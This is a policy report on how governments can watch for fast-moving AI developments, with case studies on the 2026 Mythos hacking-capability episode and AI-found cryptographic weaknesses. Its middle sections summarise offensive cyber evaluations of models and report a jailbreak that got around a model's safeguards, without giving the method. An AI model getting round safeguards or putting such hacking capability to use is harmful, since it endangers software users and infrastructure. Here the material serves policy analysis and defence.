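# AI game-changers: how governments can identify and monitor technical leaps and societal shocks that demand a rapid policy response

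## What counts as an AI game-changer and what a watch list does

An AI game-changer is a development in artificial intelligence, or a consequence of one, that makes existing policy inadequate faster than normal policymaking can repair it. Governments usually adapt to new technology through inquiries, consultations, budgets and legislation, which are quick enough for most technologies but have begun to be too slow for some developments in AI. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. In June alone, the US government set up voluntary pre-release reviews, banned access to the model worldwide and lifted the ban again (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026).

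A development is an AI game-changer when its warning time is shorter than the response time of the policy that has to deal with it. Warning time is the interval between a usable warning and the harm. Response time is the interval between a decision to act and the moment the action takes effect. A large development that leaves policy enough time to respond does not qualify. The same comparison is familiar from flood planning, where Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019) write in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* that detecting a change and adapting to it "should not be slower than the change itself".

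The same notice can be enough for one policy and far too short for another. Software companies with early access to Mythos used it to find and patch their own vulnerabilities, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead may have been all they needed. Vaccines, protective stockpiles and pathogen surveillance take far longer, so a comparable jump in AI's biological skill with the same notice would be much worse. Some steps are also irreversible. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, no government can recall it. Governments can therefore usefully restrict such a model only before its release, even if the harm arrives much later.

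Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, calculate the latest moment to decide by taking the point at which the present policy will fail and subtracting the lead time of its replacement. If a defence takes nine months to build and the policy will fail in six, the decision is already three months late. Governments also need time between receiving a warning and deciding what to do about it, which neither warning time nor response time measures separately. They can lose weeks to arguments over what the warning means, who is in charge and who pays. Shortening this interval is much of the reason to prepare in advance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what would follow if AI systems took over AI research and sharply accelerated it. It recommends faster institutional responses and ready-made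 emergency plans because there would be less time to adapt.

### Four families

Possible game-changers fall into four families.

- Capability jumps are sudden gains in what a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can do.
- Mass job loss is displacement too fast for ordinary labour-market policy to absorb. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, in a statement covered in The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*, warned of a possible transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution and much quicker.
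- System failures are malfunctions of AI in use that are serious enough to need an emergency response, and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) takes up the question of when such an incident should become an international matter.
- Unexpected international moves are acts by another state or a foreign company that upset the assumptions behind a policy, such as a conflict over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips.

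The families need different evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They argue that labour-market measures can follow observed effects, such as displacement and falling wages. Waiting for these effects assumes that disruption unfolds over years. They concede that sudden automation could outpace this approach, and that unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years to build.

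The data may also be late. At an event covered by Stanford University (2026), panellists worried that official statistics would not appear fast enough to guide policy on AI and jobs. In November 2024, the US National Academies had already called for near real-time tracking of AI progress and its effects on work (Blatt, 2024).

### From indicator to response

A watch list is a maintained list of possible game-changers, each with its indicators, an owner and a planned response. An indicator is something measurable that tends to change before or during the event. A threshold is the level of the indicator at which the owner judges the situation to have changed. A trigger links that threshold in advance to the response, which is a specific action by a named body.

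The whole chain is easiest to see in a plan for floods. OCHA's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), a plan from the United Nations office that coordinates humanitarian aid, covered monsoon flooding of the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. Its indicator was the river's forecast flow and water level at one gauging station. The first threshold was a likelihood above 50%, ten days ahead, that the flow would pass 100,000 cubic metres per second, roughly a one-in-five-year flood. Crossing it released money for readiness work from the $5.34 million set aside by a UN emergency fund. The second threshold, a five-day forecast of water 0.85 metres above the official danger level, allowed agencies to spend the full sum, much of it on payments of about $53 each to 61,500 households. A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent checked the forecasts twice a day and was responsible for confirming each trigger.

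The UN's relief coordinator approved the plan on 26 June 2020. According to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, the river forecast reached the readiness trigger eight days later and full activation followed on 11 July. In July 2024 the fund allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of a flood alert, and Alhassan reports that the UN and its partners reached some 430,000 people within five days. The fund could act that fast only because the parties had already settled who would pay, for what and on whose word. The order of events matters too. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise* (Stephens, Bell and Lawrence, 2018) puts an early signal first, then the trigger, then the level at which harm begins.

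A forecast differs from a watch list but feeds into one, since somebody has to estimate how likely each entry is. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. A risk register ranks threats by likelihood and impact, a style of preparation that *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes as "predict-then-act". The ranking helps with priorities but doesn't set the threshold at which a named official must act. Scenarios describe several futures so that planners can test a policy against each of them. To know when to revise a plan, planners also need signposts, which are observable signs that the world is moving towards one scenario. General horizon scanning is even less specific, and Haasnoot and colleagues contrast it with monitoring that serves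 a particular plan and its next decision.

A watch list shares one weakness with scenarios. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points out that preparations for a specific scenario rarely generalise, and that even the most likely scenario will probably not arrive as predicted. Raso and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that two uncertainties can share a single signpost if both call for the same action. A planner whose only option is to raise the levees, for example, can watch streamflow without separating the effects of rainfall and land use. Similarly, one entry can cover a wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospital software whether the model behind it is domestic or foreign, because both cases call for much the same emergency patching.

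The more serious objection is that AI has no equivalent of the river gauge. Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off strategic responses. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts disagree about what it means when one is crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Yet the same report recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. Both recommendations can be followed if the trigger automatically starts only a small part of the response. It can require a named body to investigate within days and let people who know the circumstances decide on any drastic measure.

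The usefulness of a watch list depends heavily on the quality of its indicators. Raso and colleagues treat an indicator's informativeness as the product of relevance (how closely the quantity tracks the thing that matters) and observability (how well the available data reveal the quantity). The two often conflict. Flood planners care about the 100-year flood, for example, but it is so rare that observing a change in it would take far too long. Haasnoot and colleagues find a related tradeoff. Measures of outside conditions, such as spending on computing power in the case of AI, tend to change early, while measures of actual damage, such as unemployment, change late but are more persuasive. A list with only early indicators may therefore fail to persuade anyone to act, and one with only persuasive indicators may prompt action after the harm has occurred.

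### When an uncertain warning justifies action

Suppose an event has probability p and would cause a loss L. Acting costs C and avoids a share r of the loss. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting costs C plus the part of the loss that still gets through, p(1 − r)L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than prL, or

p > C/(rL).

The rule comes from weather forecasting. *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021) traces the simpler form, p > C/L, to a 1952 paper by Thompson, and credits Murphy in 1976 with extending the model to cases where protection reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

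If an action costs $2 billion and would halve a possible loss of $100 billion, it is worth taking once the probability of that loss exceeds 2/(0.5 × 100), or 4%. An official who waits until the event is more likely than not is using a threshold more than twelve times too high.

No one knows these quantities well for AI, a field of deep uncertainty in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even the range of outcomes. The rule still helps because it shows which disagreements affect the decision. If credible estimates of p run from 5% to 40%, they all exceed the 4% threshold, and the government can act without settling the dispute. It cannot do so if they run from 1% to 10%, because some estimates then fall below the threshold.

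People can abuse the rule by setting L so high that the bar falls almost to zero and any precaution seems justified. Sarma and colleagues make this complaint about arguments from catastrophic risk in general. They add that the costs of acting early are easy to undercount, among them compliance burdens that favour large incumbents, obstacles to defensive uses of AI and research that nobody ever starts. Including those costs in C is one safeguard. Another is r, since a measure that would avoid little of the loss fails the test even at quite high probabilities. Delay also lowers r. If the same $2 billion action comes late and avoids only a tenth of the loss, the bar rises from 4% to 20%.

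### False alarms and two-step responses

Even a good indicator of a rare event will mostly give false alarms, because quiet periods far outnumber events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each quarter, and an indicator catches 90% of events but gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet quarters. Over 400 quarters, there would be about 4 events, of which the indicator would catch 3.6, and 396 quiet quarters, which would produce 19.8 false alarms. About 15% of the alarms (3.6 of 23.4) would be correct. If the event were ten times rarer, less than 2% would be correct.

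American tornado warnings save lives, although about 70% of them are false alarms by the figure Howard and colleagues use. Their survey of nearly 500 firms in and around Dallas–Fort Worth suggests that it helps to state the odds. In the survey, 80% of firms said they would take costly protective action after an ordinary yes-or-no warning, but only 19% said they would if told the chance of a tornado was 25%. A probability lets each recipient decide how likely a threat must be before it acts, so a finance ministry and a hospital could use different thresholds for the same AI warning.

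How many false alarms a government should tolerate depends on whether it wants to limit its average losses or its worst ones. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers an event with a 1-in-30 chance, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. A forecaster who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms in about 8% of periods without the event, while one who wants to limit the worst 1% of outcomes should accept about 23%. These percentages are illustrations, because the model assumes that the chance of the event is constant and that periods are independent, and neither is safe to assume for AI. Still, a government guarding against ruinous losses has reason to set a more sensitive alarm than one concerned with average losses.

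At 15%, an alarm in the earlier example clears the 4% bar for the $2 billion action, although it will be wrong about 85% of the time. It would not justify an action costing $10 billion, for which the bar is 20%. The most worth spending at any moment is prL, and it changes with the evidence and with the time left:

| State of the evidence | Chance of the event | Share of loss still avoidable | Most worth spending |
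|---|---|---|---|
| Before the indicator is read | 1% | 50% | $0.5 billion |
| After one alarm | 15% | 50% | $7.7 billion |
| After two independent alarms | 77% | 50% | $38 billion |
| After two independent alarms, with time lost | 77% | 10% | $7.7 billion |

The first alarm should therefore trigger inexpensive readiness work that officials will not regret if nothing happens, such as extra testing, staff on call and draft orders. A second alarm can then justify more expensive measures. In the last row, confirmation takes so long that only a tenth of the loss remains avoidable, so the added certainty brings no benefit. Readiness work is worthwhile because it keeps r high while officials wait for confirmation.

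The 77% also depends on the second indicator being independent of the first. Raso and colleagues warn that signposts which depend heavily on each other give a false sense of confirmation. If two benchmarks reward the same skill, the second adds little evidence to the first.

The flood plans follow this two-step pattern. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Nepal* sets a readiness trigger on a seven-day forecast and an action trigger on a three-day one, with funds approved beforehand on a "no-regrets basis". But in Bangladesh, on the most natural reading of OCHA's analysis of past data, both alarms occurred in only 40% of cases. The readiness alarm occurred alone in 30%, and the five-day action alarm came without a readiness alarm in the other 30%. Under the Bangladesh plan, the fund would approve the money at once if the action trigger came first.

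## Claude Mythos Preview and the American response, April to June 2026

The United States had no plan of this kind for a jump in AI hacking ability when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had found that the general-purpose model was exceptionally good at breaking into software and decided not to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of organisations whose software much of the world depends on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). This was meant to give them some time to find and repair their own flaws before attackers acquired a similar tool. Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026).

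The developer therefore saw the jump first, although anyone who followed the field could see the general direction. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, points to sophisticated hacking skills in models throughout 2025 and a marked improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A trend like that doesn't show when the next jump will come or how large it will be.

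### What the model could do

Attacking software takes two skills: finding a weakness (vulnerability discovery) and then working out how to use it to break in (exploit development).

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured their hacking abilities since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden flag. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed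 an average of 22 steps, while the next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say how it would perform against good defences. But the model's results were still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing effort, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better than the model did in the tests.

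Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were using results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

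Epoch AI found the gain in vulnerability discovery much harder to establish. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and reported four false positives, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

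This distinction affects the policy. If the main advance was in exploit development, attackers can exploit a flaw sooner after it is discovered, and defenders have to patch faster. Giving the owners of important software a head start addresses that problem fairly directly.

### Eight weeks to a voluntary order

Companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure, and the White House began to intervene informally. It blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Officials cited national security and, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, a shortage of computing power. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* objected that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could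 in theory have refused, but that would have damaged its relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

A formal policy took longer because officials disagreed about its content and about who should run it. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models that companies submit voluntarily. The intelligence agencies also wanted to lead, while the Treasury Secretary was leading much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested a process like the one for approving new drugs, and the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him.

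President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he spoke beforehand with David Sacks, his former AI and crypto czar, and with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop AI. He postponed the signing hours before the ceremony, saying the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. PYMNTS reported that Musk denied pressing for the delay.

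Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, 56 days after Anthropic's announcement. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

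In watch-list terms, the order named an owner and gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop an indicator and a threshold. It did not require any action if the threshold was crossed. The next emergency came ten days after the order, well before the agencies' deadline.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a more capable successor: Claude Fable 5, which was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

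At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). News Times (2026) quoted the letter's operative sentence, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

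The directive therefore left Americans free to use both models, but it applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would have to disable both models for all customers worldwide because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

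Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular activity. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

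- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The department could act within three days of the release because both powers already existed, but they were a poor fit. Mayer Brown, also a law firm, notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The department had also applied a provision about particular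 countries to every foreigner in the world. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require it. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", although he said CAISI was responsible for such assessments.

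Anthropic's own tests suggest that the directive prevented very little. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Amazon's researchers had obtained a working exploit for just one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government has not published its own evidence. But if the result is right, r, the share of the loss that the action avoids, was so close to zero that no probability p could satisfy the rule p > C/(rL).

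Officials may not have had this comparison on the afternoon of 12 June, but they could still have responded in two steps. As an inexpensive first step, they could have asked Anthropic to block the reported technique while CAISI tried the same prompts on other models, and kept the export controls in reserve.

### How the restrictions ended

The government next turned to OpenAI, but without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI complied the next day with a preview for around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In its announcement,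 OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default.

Also on 26 June, Lutnick allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 remained restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that another letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

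By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Nobody has published the standard that Anthropic had to meet. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that officials lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of June, but OpenAI had never been formally restricted. On 26 June OpenAI was still promising general availability "in the coming weeks".

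### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, while both Anthropic models were still offline, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They said that adversaries were already using AI, but did not predict a particular attack.

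CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interprets the statement as a warning that advanced hacking models would be publicly available within months. It adds that open models have usually been six to eight months behind those of the leading companies. On that estimate, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October and December 2026. Anthropic's announcement therefore gave perhaps half a year's warning, and the government took nearly a third of that time to issue an order that did not yet contain a threshold.

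The agencies gave familiar advice to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported software, limit access and rehearse for breaches. They also urged defenders to use AI. Two of the six signatories were American officials, and the US government was then keeping Anthropic's newest models from defenders in the other four countries.

### Crackdown or helplessness

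Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that a government which improvises will end up in a bad position whether or not it can still stop a dangerous model. If it can, it will tend to stop the model completely, because it has no tests or standards for separating tolerable risks from intolerable ones. If it can't, it has to accept whatever follows. They regard Mythos as a comparatively easy case and expect three other cases to be harder.

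The first is biology, where defences are slow to build. Mythos Preview's hacking skill emerged from training in software engineering, and they expect training in biological research to produce weapons-related skills in the same way.

Reviewers can take account of the safeguards on a closed model like Fable 5, but attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model once they have downloaded it. Reviewers must therefore judge an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards, and perhaps very few capable models would pass. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that without suitable tests prepared in advance, security agencies will easily persuade political leaders that a ban is the only option.

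A chip shortage is their clearest example of helplessness. If computing power becomes scarce just as the military comes to depend on AI, the government may regret exports it approved years earlier and cannot reverse. They acknowledge the objection that electricity, rather than chips, is now the bottleneck.

They also worry that if officials act on whatever comes to their attention, a developer that discovers a dangerous capability has a reason to keep quiet. Events in spring 2026 give this some support. Anthropic publicised its model's abilities and faced close control, while GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable according to tests that Kahn cites, did not face the same scrutiny. The later request to OpenAI weakens the point a little, because the company had shown GPT-5.6 to the government, which did respond to what the model could do.

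Leicht and Phillips-Robins wrote in July, after the June crackdown, so it illustrates their argument but is not a successful prediction. The episode also ended between their two extremes. Within 18 days, the government and Anthropic had improvised a list of trusted users, a repair and a return to service. They could do this only because Anthropic still controlled the model and could switch it off, change its safeguards and switch it on again. No one can do that with an open-weight model after release, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins's argument is most convincing for these models. It is weaker on chips, where the harm depends on a shortage that may not occur in the form they describe.

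### The case for restraint

Sacks, a venture capitalist who stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March, feared that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and slow down new models. He also thought a later administration could easily make the tests compulsory. He believes America is in a race with China and could lose it because of regulation.

The investor Marc Andreessen has opposed AI regulation for longer. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, reported on his 7,000-word manifesto against "doomers". Leicht and Phillips-Robins say both men dismiss most of the dangers as hypothetical. Andreessen's firm also makes a strategic argument. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) contend that developers around the world will build on open models because they are cheap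 and easy to modify. A rule that discourages American open models could therefore leave another country to supply the models those developers use.

Sacks's prediction about licensing quickly came true. By 26 June, one leading developer needed government permission to serve foreigners and another was releasing its new model only to approved partners. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay the Foundation for American Innovation published that day, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. That threat made the voluntary scheme much like what Sacks had feared.

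Abandoning the executive order would not necessarily have prevented this. The White House was already restricting access to Mythos Preview before Trump signed the order, and the June directive relied on existing export law. Published standards might have restrained Lutnick more than having no order, and they would at least have given Anthropic something to cite.

The claim that the dangers are hypothetical is weaker. The British tests and Epoch AI's index show a real jump, and Sacks conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". Yet the sceptics whom Epoch AI discusses were right that the launch of GPT-5.5 had led to no cyber catastrophe. The June directive had immediate drawbacks, and Chinese models that could reportedly do the same things remained available throughout. The case for restraint is therefore a strong argument against that directive, but not a good reason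 to avoid preparing. The most useful measure in this episode, Glasswing, was a company's voluntary decision. Advocates of restraint can fairly claim it as a success, but the next developer may not make the same choice.

### What a watch list could have contained

One entry could have used the number of steps a model completes in The Last Ones. Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 of 32. If the threshold had been half the steps and testing had been prompt, the alarm would have come about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The planned response could have been modest: choosing a lead agency, agreeing on which defenders should get early access and settling how to judge a jailbreak. This threshold is easy to pick in hindsight. The AI Security Institute also expects simulations without defenders to become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best models,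 so the entry's owner would have to keep replacing the test.

Safeguard failures needed a separate entry, because Lutnick could not have judged from a hacking benchmark how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily it can be turned into a real attack and how easily others can discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would have scored close to the bottom on the first measure. A government could have high scores trigger emergency restrictions and low scores trigger a deadline for repair, with CAISI checking the developer's scoring.

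## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography, July to December 2026

On 28 July 2026, four weeks after the US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's newest models, the company reported that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Cryptography is the set of methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. These weaknesses differ from the flaws Project Glasswing's partners were repairing, which were mostly programmers' mistakes that a software update can fix.

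### Why a theorem can be a security event

When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a digital signature to confirm that the site is genuine and then encrypts the traffic. Both steps depend on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, a computer can instantly multiply two prime numbers as large as those used in practice, but no published method can recover them from their product in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the two main systems on the web, depends on this problem. The other, elliptic-curve cryptography, depends on a different problem and uses shorter keys.

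Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Confidence that they are comes from decades of failed attempts to solve them efficiently, and engineers choose keys long enough to make the best known attack impractical. A better attack simultaneously weakens every system that uses the method, and the only remedy may be to replace the method.

New attacks can also expose data that was encrypted in the past. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. If data must stay secret for S years and replacing the encryption takes M years, any attack that arrives within S + M years puts the data at risk. For example, a medical record that must stay private for 20 years, on a system that takes four years to convert, is exposed to an attack up to 24 years away. Signatures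 are less vulnerable because a forgery is useful only while someone still accepts the old key.

Governments were already replacing RSA and elliptic curves because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The main ones are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

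### HAWK and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

HAWK was a candidate for a further post-quantum signature standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in computing charges. The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in lattices. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removed much of its appeal.

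Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June. They confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after publication (The Hacker News, 2026). No product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted, thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was in the middle of choosing new algorithms, unless AI were to undermine all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on.

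Mythos Preview also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack does not affect the full cipher. The model took about a week to devise it, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A government that receives a similar report about a deployed system may also need about a month to check it before knowing whether to act.

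The October result, a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was more abstract. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of yes or no for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis held that no method could avoid exponential growth. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed it. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). Fortnow (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, whose core algorithm an internal model had found on 16 October.

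The refutation does not break deployed encryption. It concerns how running time grows as problems become arbitrarily large, while real keys have fixed lengths. RSA never relied on the hypothesis. Mathematicians have long known factoring methods whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, which is partly why RSA keys are long. An attacker could in principle translate an encryption problem into 3-SAT, but the translated problem would have far more variables than the key has bits, which could cancel the gain in speed. P versus NP, the larger question of whether problems like 3-SAT have truly efficient solutions, remains open.

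The result does weaken a common argument for trusting encryption. Most specialists had believed the hypothesis for over two decades, partly because nobody could refute it, and confidence in RSA and elliptic curves has a similar basis. The comparison is imperfect, because factoring has been studied far more than most such problems. Still, by the end of October, an official who had treated the risk of a mathematical break as negligible had good reason to reconsider.

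### The undisclosed findings

By then the government knew more than the public did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had been talking privately with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

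The request became public on 3 December, when the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The request was already weeks old, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters then reported that Google had paused too. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of the Reuters story, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. But on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

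The public warnings were confusing. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice problems, including those behind two of NIST's new standards. Independent cryptographers said it wasn't practical. Two days later, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Many readers took the warning to be about the lattice paper. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

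On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI to clear this up. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice paper. The companies said they had told the government promptly and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The statement did not mention a pause.

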